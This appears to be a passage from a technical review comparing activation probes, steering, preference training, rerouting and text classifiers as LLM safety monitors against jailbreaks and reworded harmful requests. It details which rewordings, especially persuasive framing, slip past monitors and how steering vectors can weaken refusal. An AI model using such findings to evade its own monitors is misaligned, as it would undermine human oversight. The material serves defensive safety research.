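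A monitor that reads late layers might therefore catch some jailbreaks that an early-layer monitor misses. But the late-layer probes may have been detecting whether the model was about to refuse. When He and colleagues translated two of the three probe directions into vocabulary, one end corresponded to words such as "Sure" and the other to words such as "Sorry" and "cannot". They also found correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between how safe a jailbreak scored on the probe and how far it shifted the attention heads that promote compliance or refusal. These correlations are consistent with that interpretation but do not show which change causes the other.

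Both studies measured the harm signal on jailbroken harmful requests. A probe can still be useful if jailbreaks lower this signal, because harmful requests may still score higher than harmless ones. Testing this requires harmless requests that are also unusually worded.

### The rewording set

Mishra and colleagues assembled 2,248 reworded prompts from existing requests in October 2026. They chose misleading rewordings that make harmful requests look more innocent or unfamiliar, and harmless requests look suspicious. Each prompt keeps the original request's harm label. The table also shows how often the median model refused each kind of prompt.

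| Component | Label | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rewording (question form, slang, technical terms, dialect, misspelling) | harmful | 662 | 65% |
| Persuasive framing (an argument that makes the request seem legitimate) | harmful | 750 | 5% |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping | harmful | 300 | 24% |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping | harmless | 300 | 4% |
| Alarming wording | harmless | 236 | 4% |

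The first four components come from two public benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and WildJailbreak. A language model produced the last component by changing one or two words or phrases in ordinary instructions so that they sounded violent or criminal, and a second model checked that each instruction still asked for the same thing. The researchers checked only ten of these pairs by hand, and about two were weak.

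The tests covered 38 activation readers on the same 15 models used to study judgment and plan. The 19 readers at each of the two token positions included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and several refusal directions. Some readers were trained with Latent Guard's original recipe of 100 examples per class. Others were trained on larger sets of up to 2,000 examples per class, which included subtler kinds of harm and harmless requests that sound harmful.

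Mishra and colleagues trained three text classifiers on the same examples. One used the frequencies of words and word pairs. The other two used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate, much smaller model produces to represent a sentence's meaning. As with the word-count classifiers in earlier tests, a probe has to beat these classifiers to show that access to activations helps.

On requests like those in training, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The embedding classifiers reached 0.98 to 0.99 and the word-frequency classifier 0.96 to 0.98.

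### Comparing monitors at a matched false-alarm rate

A monitor can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts of every kind. Comparing monitors at their own thresholds therefore mixes how well each one ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones with how its threshold is calibrated. Mishra and colleagues removed the effect of calibration by allowing each monitor as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produced.

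The median model refused 4.5% of the 536 harmless reworded prompts, or about 24 of them. To test a monitor on that model, the tester sorts the harmless prompts by score and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags exactly 24. The tester then counts how many harmful prompts score above the threshold. If the monitor catches a share $\mathrm{TPR}_s$ of the harmful prompts and the model refuses a share $\hat\pi$, the monitor's gain is

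$$\Delta = \mathrm{TPR}_s - \hat\pi.$$

Llama 3 8B, for example, refused 15.5% of the harmless prompts and 63.7% of the harmful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Latent Guard at the last instruction token caught 34.1% of the harmful prompts, so its gain over the model's refusals was −0.296.

The choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion. Mishra and colleagues also set thresholds on plainly worded harmless requests, of which the median model refuses about 1%. A linear probe with 2,000 training examples per class then flagged 72% of the persuasive requests that the model had answered and 79% of the harmful jailbreak-style ones. At the same threshold, the probe also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, and Latent Guard's original version flagged 30%. The monitors were reacting to unusual wording as well as to harm, so the high detection rates are weaker evidence than they seem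 for Zhao and colleagues' claim that the harm signal survives a jailbreak.

The matched comparison has its own limitations. About 24 prompts determine the threshold for a typical model, so a few odd examples can move it. The comparison also uses labelled examples of the rewordings being tested, which an operator may not have. It measures how well a monitor could do with a suitable threshold, and the monitor may do worse in use.

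AUROC is not a substitute for the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and an operator can usually tolerate only a few false alarms. With the same 2,000 training examples per class, the word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of 0.75 and Latent Guard 0.65, yet each caught about 24% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

### What each monitor caught

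The next table gives medians over the 15 models. "Caught" is the share of harmful reworded prompts that a monitor flagged at the matched false-alarm rate. Llama Guard 3, the separately trained safety classifier, received no further training.

| Detector | Examples per class | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 100 | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 2,000 | 0.65 | 24% |
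| Linear probe, last instruction token | 2,000 | 0.809 | 32% |
| Neural-network probe, last instruction token | 2,000 | 0.809 | 36% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 2,000 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 2,000 | 0.794 | 33% |
| Sentence embeddings, neural network | 2,000 | 0.811 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | none added | 0.811 | 40% |
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32% |
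| Latent Guard, last template token | 100 | 0.779 | 44% |

When read at the position Zhao and colleagues recommended, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model itself refused in 13 of the 15 models, and it did not catch clearly more in any of them. The word-frequency classifier had a higher AUROC than the original Latent Guard in every model. The classifier had 20 times as many training examples, but giving Latent Guard the same number barely improved it.

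The linear probe did much better with those examples, partly because it reads one well-chosen layer, whereas Latent Guard averages over all of them. Reading Latent Guard's difference-of-means direction at a single layer raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.741, and learning the weights raised it to 0.806. Latent Guard users could make the first change without designing a new classifier.

The probe scored only 0.015 higher than logistic regression on sentence embeddings, and was clearly ahead in just 3 models. With 500 examples per class, the best activation reader at the last instruction token reached 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the embeddings. On the whole set, the activations at that token added little to what the probe could have obtained from the text.

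Poor calibration and poor ranking both contributed to Latent Guard's failure. At its published threshold, it missed 11% of the harmful jailbreak-style prompts in Gemma 3 12B and flagged 79% of the harmless ones. In Qwen3 32B, it missed 80% and flagged 3%. A threshold that works on one model can therefore fail on another. Moving the threshold would mostly exchange misses for false alarms, because the two error rates added up to between 78% and 96% in every model, compared with 100% for random flagging.

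Llama Guard 3 had more of a calibration problem. Rewording the requests lowered its AUROC by at most 0.03 on any component. But when the requests it had flagged in plain form were given a persuasive framing, it flagged only 11% of them, because the scores of the rest fell below its threshold.

### The gain at the last template token

Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful prompts when the only change was to read the last template token instead of the last instruction token. The statistic and the 200 training examples stayed the same. It did better than the model's own refusals in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

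Any such gain has to come from harmful prompts that the model counts as having answered. Let $h_{\text{ans}}$ be the share of those that the monitor flags, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ the share it flags among the harmful prompts that the model refused. Then

$$\Delta = (1-\hat\pi)\,h_{\text{ans}} - \hat\pi\,(1-h_{\text{ref}}).$$

The median values are $\hat\pi = 0.32$, $h_{\text{ans}} = 0.18$ and $h_{\text{ref}} = 0.94$. The monitor flags 18% of the answered prompts, which adds $0.68 \times 0.18 = 0.12$. It misses 6% of the refused ones, which subtracts $0.32 \times 0.06 = 0.02$. The net gain is about 0.10, although Mishra and colleagues report a median gain of 0.074.

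The two figures differ because each median can come from a different model. The median refusal rate comes from Gemma 3 27B, the median $h_{\text{ans}}$ from Qwen3 32B, and the median gain from Qwen2.5 7B. Within one model, the equation holds apart from rounding. Qwen2.5 7B refused 25.5% of harmful prompts, and the monitor flagged 11% of the prompts the model answered and 96% of those it refused. That gives $0.745 \times 0.11 - 0.255 \times 0.04 = 0.072$, close to the reported 0.074. For the same reason, subtracting the median refusal rate (0.321) from the median share caught (0.439) gives 0.118, which is not the median gain either.

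Much of the gain may come from the researchers' rule, which identified refusals by a fixed list of phrases. In an audit of 135 harmful prompts that this rule counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently from the list. Among 12 prompts that the monitor had flagged and the rule had missed, three or four replies began by complying outright. The monitor therefore catches some real failures, but nobody has yet measured how many using full judgments of the replies.

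The score also behaved like a measure of how the model was about to respond. A refusal direction built in the style of Arditi and colleagues at the same position caught almost exactly as many harmful prompts. Training on more harm labels made probes at that position worse. A linear probe's gain fell from 0.082 with 100 examples per class to 0.032 with 500 and −0.025 with 2,000, while its score became less closely tied to the model's decision. If the activations there had mainly encoded harm independently of that decision, more harm labels should have helped.

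The same pattern appeared across all 38 readers. Those whose scores closely followed the individual model's decision had median gains of 0.04 to 0.10, while the others gained at most 0.03. Following the decision closely was not enough, though. The probability that the reply would begin with a typical refusal word followed it most closely of all, but caught slightly fewer harmful prompts than the refusal itself. The more successful scores also contained information about how near the model had come to refusing.

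A monitor of this kind misses requests that the model also fails to refuse. With Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasive requests were answered by the model and missed by both versions of Latent Guard and by Llama Guard 3.

### Where activations did better than text

Persuasive framing also produced the clearest advantage for activations. To isolate the effect of rewording, Mishra and colleagues measured how well a monitor separated the original requests from plainly worded prompts of the other class, then measured again with the reworded versions in place of the originals. The difference in AUROC is the loss due to rewording.

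For Latent Guard at the last instruction token, surface rewording lowered AUROC by 0.08 with 100 training examples per class and by only 0.02 with 2,000. Persuasive framing lowered it by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model, and this loss persisted with more training data. Unlike the embedding classifiers, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class eliminated the loss. On persuasively framed requests, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of logistic regression on embeddings, and the probe did better in all 15 models.

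The probe's AUROC in that result comes from comparing persuasive harmful requests with plainly worded harmless ones, so it does not show that the probe solves persuasion. At the matched false-alarm rate, where the harmless prompts were reworded as well, no reader at the last instruction token caught more than 26% of the persuasive requests. This was still far above the 4.7% that the model itself refused. The order reversed for surface rewording, where the model refused 64.8% and most of these readers caught between 30% and 62%. The overall ranking of detectors therefore depends partly on the mix of rewordings in the test.

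The gain over refusal also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. The table gives the median gain, in percentage points, when the matched false-alarm rate is computed from all the harmless prompts or from only one kind.

| Detector | All harmless prompts | Jailbreak-style only | Alarming wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | −10.2 | −13.8 | −2.2 |
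| Latent Guard, last template token | +7.4 | +9.5 | +11.4 |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples, last instruction token | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Sentence embeddings, neural network | +1.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |

The linear probe was far better than refusal at separating harmful prompts from alarming but harmless ones. It gave most of the harmless prompts low scores, so the tester could lower the threshold a long way before the probe produced as many false alarms as the model, and the lower threshold caught many more harmful prompts. The probe's scores mostly did not track the model's refusals, so here a largely independent measure of harm did outperform the model's behaviour.

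The low threshold also flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, of which the model refused only 4%. A service that receives many alarming idioms and hardly any elaborate role-play might accept this tradeoff, but one with the opposite traffic should not.

The probe's training data included harmless requests from over-refusal benchmarks, and these requests resemble the alarming prompts in the test. This similarity probably explains part of the probe's success, but it cannot explain all of it, because the embedding classifiers were trained on the same examples and gained only about 3 points.

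### Rewriting the request before judging it

A developer can also try to remove the unusual wording before the request reaches the safeguard. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, start from the principle that if two inputs have the same meaning and are equally harmful, a safe response to one should guarantee a safe response to the other. They found that models often violate this principle when the same content is structured differently. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers report how consistently a model behaves across equivalent versions of a request, alongside the usual benchmark score.

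Broomfield and colleagues proposed a Structure Rewriting Guardrail. A language model first turns the input $P$ into a plain English instruction $C(P)$ that states its core intent. The chat model $B$ then answers the plain version, and the system chooses its reply by the rule

$$\text{reply}(P) = \begin{cases} B(C(P)) & \text{if } B \text{ refuses } C(P),\\ B(P) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A user who sends a harmless request therefore gets an answer to the original wording, and the rewrite serves only as a check. The check takes two extra model runs that an activation probe does not require, one to rewrite the request and one to answer the rewrite.

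The guardrail was tested on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against the two types of image-based attack that had worked best on that model. It was compared with NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that uses a language model to moderate conversations.

| System | Attack success rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| With structure rewriting | 6% | 17% |

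The rewriting guardrail stopped about as many attacks as NeMo and added only 4 percentage points to GPT-4o's own false-alarm rate, a much better tradeoff than NeMo's. However, the test included only 90 harmless instructions, each in two image formats.

The method works only if the rewriting model recovers what the user is asking and the chat model refuses the plain version. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the chat model, and used GPT-4o for both. Persuasive framing may be harder to handle than text inside an image, because the justification is part of the user's request. Keeping the justification might preserve its effect on the chat model, but removing it might make a legitimate request look harmful. The experiment with the guardrail did not include such requests.

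Rewriting could also be combined with activation-level safeguards. Broomfield and colleagues suggest using the model's activations to detect whether it refuses the plain version, although they used a separate evaluator because they had no access to GPT-4o's internals. A safeguard could instead apply a harm probe to the rewritten request, which would be closer to the plainly worded prompts on which Mishra and colleagues' monitors were nearly perfect. A tester could check whether this restores the monitors' accuracy by rewriting all 2,248 of Mishra and colleagues' prompts, including the harmless ones, and repeating the comparison at the matched false-alarm rate.

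## Comparing activation-level safeguards with the alternatives

An operator can also protect a model without using its activations, by training it to prefer safe replies or by running a separate classifier on the text of each conversation. An activation-level safeguard that works less well on reworded requests may still be worth keeping if these alternatives do no better, cost much more or fail on different requests. Deciding this requires training every method on the same data and testing them all against the same attacks.

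In September 2026, Guan, Chen and Pan compared activation-level safeguards with alternatives in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. For control, which makes a model less likely to write something harmful, they compared steering with preference training. For monitoring, which detects harmful text, they compared harm probes with text classifiers.

### Preference training and three kinds of steering

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred reply $y^+$ is safe and the rejected reply $y^-$ is unsafe. Training minimises

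$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply to the prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Guan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the safe reply by 10 and lowers that of the unsafe one by 10, the bracket is 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. DPO changes the model's weights, so it adds no work when the model is in use.

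The three steering methods do not change the model's weights. All three learned from the same 5,406 pairs of replies as DPO, taken from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the difference between the mean activations of safe and unsafe replies at their last token. Probe-based steering trains a linear probe to tell safe replies from unsafe ones and uses the probe's weights as the steering vector. Each of these two methods rescales its vector to length 1 and adds that same vector for every request.

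Flow-based steering instead trains a small neural network $v$ to move the activations of unsafe replies towards those of safe ones. While the model runs, the method changes an activation in three steps,

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{T}{3}\, v(x_k, t_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2,$$

where $t_k$ marks progress along the path and $T$, which Guan and colleagues set to 0.7, controls the strength. The size and direction of the change therefore depend on the activation. The comparison did not include the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues or conditional steering, so it does not settle how those would compare with DPO.

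### Attack success and over-refusal

Guan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, all released in 2024. They put 313 harmful requests into each of two jailbreaks, a fixed role-play prompt and refusal suppression, which discourages the model from using refusal language. They used another language model to judge whether each reply gave usable help, and its judgments matched a human reviewer's on 98.6% of 624 replies. They measured over-refusal on the harmless requests in XSTest.

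They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and ran the tests again, without repeating DPO or refitting the steering. The table gives averages over the three models before and after this fine-tuning.

| Method | Role-play attack success | Refusal-suppression attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
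| CAA | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

Before the fine-tuning, DPO stopped nearly all the attacks, while CAA and probe-based steering made almost no difference. Flow-based steering stopped about a quarter of the role-play attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and caused as much over-refusal as DPO. An operator who has several thousand good pairs of replies and can train the model therefore has little reason to use any of these steering methods as the main control.

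The over-refusal averages depend heavily on the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. DPO raised over-refusal from 47.6% to 69.2% in that model, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% in the 14B model, and lowered it slightly in Llama 3.1 8B. Flow-based steering raised over-refusal in all three models, to 63.2% in the smallest. It also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 57.6% to 43.2%.

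CAA and probe-based steering may have failed partly because the added vectors were too short to have much effect. Guan and colleagues tried strengths of up to 4 at several layers, and in most cases the attack success rate barely changed. In one case, at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, CAA with a strength of 4 raised attack success from 38.8% to 61.8% and lowered over-refusal from 11.5% to 2.0%. The vector pointed from unsafe replies towards safe ones, yet it made the model more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, possibly because many of the safe replies were helpful answers rather than refusals, so the vector partly represented answering.

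### What harmless fine-tuning does to each method

With DPO, role-play attack success rose from 2.7% to 43.6% after the fine-tuning, but much of that rise reflects damage to the underlying model. Without any added safeguard, the success rate rose from 41.1% to 73.5%. DPO therefore kept most of its advantage over no safeguard, which fell from 38.4 to 29.9 percentage points under role-play and from 27.1 to 24.5 points under refusal suppression. An operator who relied on the original 2.7% would still badly underestimate the risk.

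The size of the damage differed greatly between models, as the role-play results show.

| Model | No safeguard | DPO | Flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.3% → 84.9% | 1.3% → 41.0% | 65.2% → 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6% → 39.3% | 0.0% → 2.9% | 15.3% → 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.3% → 96.2% | 6.7% → 86.9% | 11.8% → 92.7% |

DPO had a lower attack success rate than every steering method in all three models, under both attacks, before and after the fine-tuning. This ranking is the most dependable result. The averages are less dependable because they come from only three models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and the largest model accounts for much of the increase. Some of the experiments used a single training run.

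On Llama, flow-based steering's robustness to harmless fine-tuning depended on the layer where it was applied. When Guan and colleagues applied it at layer 16, the attack success rate was 15.3% before the fine-tuning and fell afterwards. At layer 8, the rate rose from 7.7% to 71.2%. An operator who chose the layer by its initial results would have picked layer 8, so the safeguard should be tested again after any change to the model's weights.

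### When there is little safety data

Steering compares best with the alternatives when training examples are scarce. Guan and colleagues varied the number of training pairs for Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a filtered set in which every prompt had one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe reply. The table shows the attack success rate under refusal suppression, which was 34.9% without a safeguard.

| Training pairs | DPO | Flow-based steering |
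|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Flow-based steering did better than DPO with up to 500 pairs, but its largest lead was about 6 percentage points, and more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. It barely improved with more data, while DPO kept improving. The lead also required clean examples. With 100 pairs from the unfiltered dataset, flow-based steering had an attack success rate of 36.4%, slightly worse than no safeguard. CAA and probe-based steering had attack success rates between 34% and 36% regardless of the number of pairs.

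These results come from the model in which flow-based steering did the most damage to general knowledge and caused the most over-refusal. An operator might use flow-based steering as a stopgap while collecting more examples, after checking that its side effects for ordinary users are acceptable.

### How a steering vector can weaken refusal

Operators also steer models for reasons unrelated to harm, such as reducing flattery. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues examined how this kind of steering affects refusal. They used CAA to build vectors for behaviours including flattery, openness and "self-awareness", and added them at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. The six models were Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024.

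Steering raised attack success by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the behaviour. When the harmful requests contained no jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points, but steering Qwen2.5 14B towards "self-awareness", for example, raised attack success from 4% to 42%. Under attack, success rates tended to change more in the larger Qwen models than in the smaller ones, even though the larger models started from lower rates.

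Li and colleagues trace these effects to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. Suppose that refusal lies along $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ and a vector for some other behaviour is $v = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $v$ to the activation $(3, 4)$ with a strength of 2 gives $(1.8, 5.6)$. The second number has moved as the operator intended, but the refusal component has fallen from 3 to 1.8. In general, adding $mv$ changes that component by

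$$m\, v^\top \hat{r} = m\,|v|\cos(v, \hat{r}).$$

A vector with a negative cosine therefore weakens refusal and one with a positive cosine strengthens it. Under one type of jailbreak, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in how steering affected attack success in five of the six models, but only 2% in the sixth, Qwen2.5 3B. The name of a behaviour was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect jailbreaks. For instance, steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made the models harder to jailbreak.

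One repair is to remove the vector's component along the refusal direction before using it. In the example, this leaves $(0, 0.8)$, which no longer changes the refusal component at that layer. In the experiments, however, this repair typically reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. In Qwen2.5 14B under one type of jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore predicts which vectors are dangerous much better than it explains the damage they do. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may recreate the component that was removed.

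The same overlap affects ordinary users. A vector that pointed along the refusal direction made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests, and one that pointed against it made them refuse fewer. Screening a new steering vector by measuring its cosine with the refusal direction takes little compute, but an operator still needs to measure attack success and over-refusal with the vector switched on.

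### Why one strength does not suit every request

Choosing the strength is a problem even for a vector made to promote refusal. In a simplified model that refuses whenever the refusal component exceeds 5, adding a fixed amount to that component gives the following results.

| Request | Original component | After adding 2.5 | After adding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 6 | 8.5 (refuses) | 10 (refuses) |
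| Harmful, reworded | 2 | 4.5 (answers) | 6 (refuses) |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 3 | 5.5 (refuses) | 7 (refuses) |
| Harmless, plainly worded | 0 | 2.5 (answers) | 4 (answers) |

Both settings cause the same false alarm, and only the stronger one catches the reworded harmful request. Adding a constant works like lowering a probe's threshold, so it can correct a calibration failure but not a ranking failure. Conditional steering and flow-based steering can in principle avoid this limitation because they vary the intervention by request, but they have to detect which requests need it.

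In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (June 2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues measured how much the right steering strength varies. They steered Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, producing 1.4 million replies. The concepts ranged from using emojis to adopting a persona, and none of the tests involved refusing harmful requests. A judge model classified each reply as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the reply no longer made sense as an answer, and successful otherwise.

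As the vector's strength increased, the share of successful replies first rose and then fell. Overall, only 11% to 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. For some concepts, replies went from unaffected to incoherent within a narrow range of strengths, while other concepts had a wide usable range. Prompts also had an effect, but a smaller one.

Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the activations at the first few tokens of the reply. On concepts absent from its training data, its F1 score averaged about 0.7 across the three outcomes. A system could use such predictions to adjust the strength for each request, but that would add another activation classifier, and these experiments do not show that it would keep working when users reword harmful requests.

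### Evaluations of rerouting since 2024

Representation rerouting performed much better than steering when Zou and colleagues introduced it in June 2024. Besides the gains on Llama 3 8B, it lowered the average attack success rate on Mistral 7B from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for a version of Mistral trained against one particular attack. Rerouting changed general benchmark scores by less than 1%.

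The comparison of rerouting with harm probes is more useful for choosing between activation-level safeguards. The table shows attack success averaged over five settings, including one with no attack, with the probes and rerouting at roughly equal false-alarm rates.

| Safeguard | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
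| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting produced the largest reduction, but the neural-network probe achieved most of it without changing the model. An operator can also adjust the probe's threshold after an update.

Later evaluations were less favorable to rerouting. Zou and colleagues had found that Llama 3's refusals on a sample of real conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, outside testers reported a rise from 4% to 38.5% on or-bench-80k, a large collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two results are compatible because ordinary conversations contain few such prompts. Training had included harmless requests with alarming words from XSTest, but this evidently did not prevent refusals of similar requests elsewhere. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-evaluated the method in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and concluded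 that the original robustness claims may be overestimated.

The more recent *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) applies rerouting to a different problem, training models to perform chosen tasks, such as sentiment analysis, and reject everything else. It compares rerouting with system prompt instructions, DPO, a probe on the model's activations, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the desired replies. The models were Mistral 7B, Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

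Rerouting generalised relatively well when the examples of unwanted requests covered few kinds of task. With more varied examples, supervised fine-tuning did best. Applying rerouting after fine-tuning often preserved the benefits of both. Rerouting was sensitive to its training settings. The probe performed well throughout but sometimes rejected requests it should have accepted.

An off-topic request is usually much easier to recognise than a disguised harmful one, so these results do not show how well rerouting handles jailbreaks. They suggest rerouting could be useful when an operator has only a narrow set of examples and cannot quickly collect more. Before using it for safety, the operator would need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because the 2024 model did worst on those.

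### Probes that monitor the reply

The case for probes is stronger in monitoring. Guan and colleagues trained four probes on 20,000 pairs of prompts and replies, using activations from layer 48 of Qwen2.5 32B, another 2024 model. Each probe read both the prompt and the reply but combined the tokens in its own way. The mean probe averaged the activations, the last-token probe used only the final one, and the attention probe learned how much weight to give each token. The rolling probe scored every token, averaged the scores over windows of 16 tokens and kept the highest average:

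$$s = \max_i \frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=i}^{i+15}\left(w^\top x_t + b\right).$$

The probes were compared with two text monitors: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on the same examples, and Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier with 4 billion parameters. The test used 346 harmful and 483 safe replies that the 32B model had written under the same two jailbreaks as before. The "caught" and "false alarms" columns use a threshold chosen to give a 5% false-alarm rate on a separate calibration set.

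| Monitor | AUROC | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 95.4% | 10.4% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% |

The text monitors ranked replies slightly better than the probes, and their thresholds transferred much better. The mean probe produced almost four times as many false alarms as intended. The calibration set contained only 51 safe replies, so two or three of them determined each threshold. A larger set might have reduced the problem for the probes.

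These AUROCs are far above the 0.62 to 0.81 that Mishra and colleagues measured for monitors reading the last instruction token of reworded requests. Replies may be easier to judge because they contain the harmful content, as Zou and colleagues argued when they proposed safeguards that act on outputs. But the tests are not directly comparable, because all the replies here came from jailbreak attempts. A monitor could therefore do well by distinguishing answers from refusals, which is easier than distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones.

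A monitor that reads a reply as the model writes it can stop harmful text early. In a separate test of this kind of monitoring, Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of harmful replies, typically raising its first alarm after 3% of the text. The rolling probe caught 91.3%, typically after 14% of the text, but raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe replies, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard. The last-token probe caught 61.8%. How a probe combines tokens therefore matters more when it reads a reply in progress than when it reads a finished one.

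The probes' main advantage is that they need little extra computation. The model has already computed the activations, so the rolling probe needs only about $2LH$ further operations for $L$ tokens with $H$ numbers per activation, or 4.5 million for 442 tokens and 5,120 numbers. A text monitor with $P$ parameters needs about $2PL$ operations, which is 3.4 trillion for Qwen3Guard, roughly 760,000 times as many. The practical saving is much smaller than this ratio, however, because the 32B model itself uses about 28 trillion operations on a conversation of that length, by the same formula. Qwen3Guard adds about 12% to that figure, and the probe adds almost nothing.

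### Blocking the replies of a weakened model

Guan and colleagues then used the rolling probe to restore the safety that DPO had lost in Qwen2.5 14B. If the probe flagged a reply after the model had finished it, the system replaced the reply with a fixed refusal. After harmless fine-tuning, the DPO model's attack success, averaged over the two jailbreaks, was 50.0%. Blocking reduced it to 4.2%, so the probe caught about 92% of the harmful replies. Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. A probe that flagged every answer would have raised it to nearly 100%, so the rolling probe did more than distinguish answers from refusals.

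Blocking also reduced the attack success rate against the flow-steered version from 63.9% to 5.6%. Asking the DPO model for a safe rewrite of a flagged reply worked as well as blocking the reply, with an over-refusal rate of 12.0%. Increasing the steering strength after an alarm was unreliable, and at some thresholds it made attacks more successful.

Guan and colleagues obtained the probe's activations by passing each finished reply through the separate 32B model, so the experiment did not show that a 14B model can monitor itself with this little compute. The extra run takes more compute than a small text monitor, and the larger model may also represent harm more clearly. The benefit was also not specific to activations. On a DPO-trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, blocking with either the rolling probe or Qwen3Guard reduced role-play attack success from 18.5% to 2.2%. Under refusal suppression, attack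 success was 1.6% with Qwen3Guard and 3.5% with the probe.

Using activations from a different model can also make a probe less accurate. When the 32B model processed conversations from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before answering, the rolling probe's AUROC was 0.887, compared with 0.955 for the fine-tuned text monitor. An operator who has to run a second model anyway will therefore usually do better with a text monitor. A probe makes most sense when it uses the activations of the model writing the reply.

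### Probes in production

Google has added probes to production deployments of Gemini, according to the acknowledgements in Kramár, Engels and colleagues' *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). This shows that probes are practical in a large service, but not how many harmful requests they catch. Guan and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that probes can fail when production traffic differs from the data used to develop them.

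Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate language models that screen the text of conversations with Claude. These classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested linear probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The best probe was nearly as robust as a small text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

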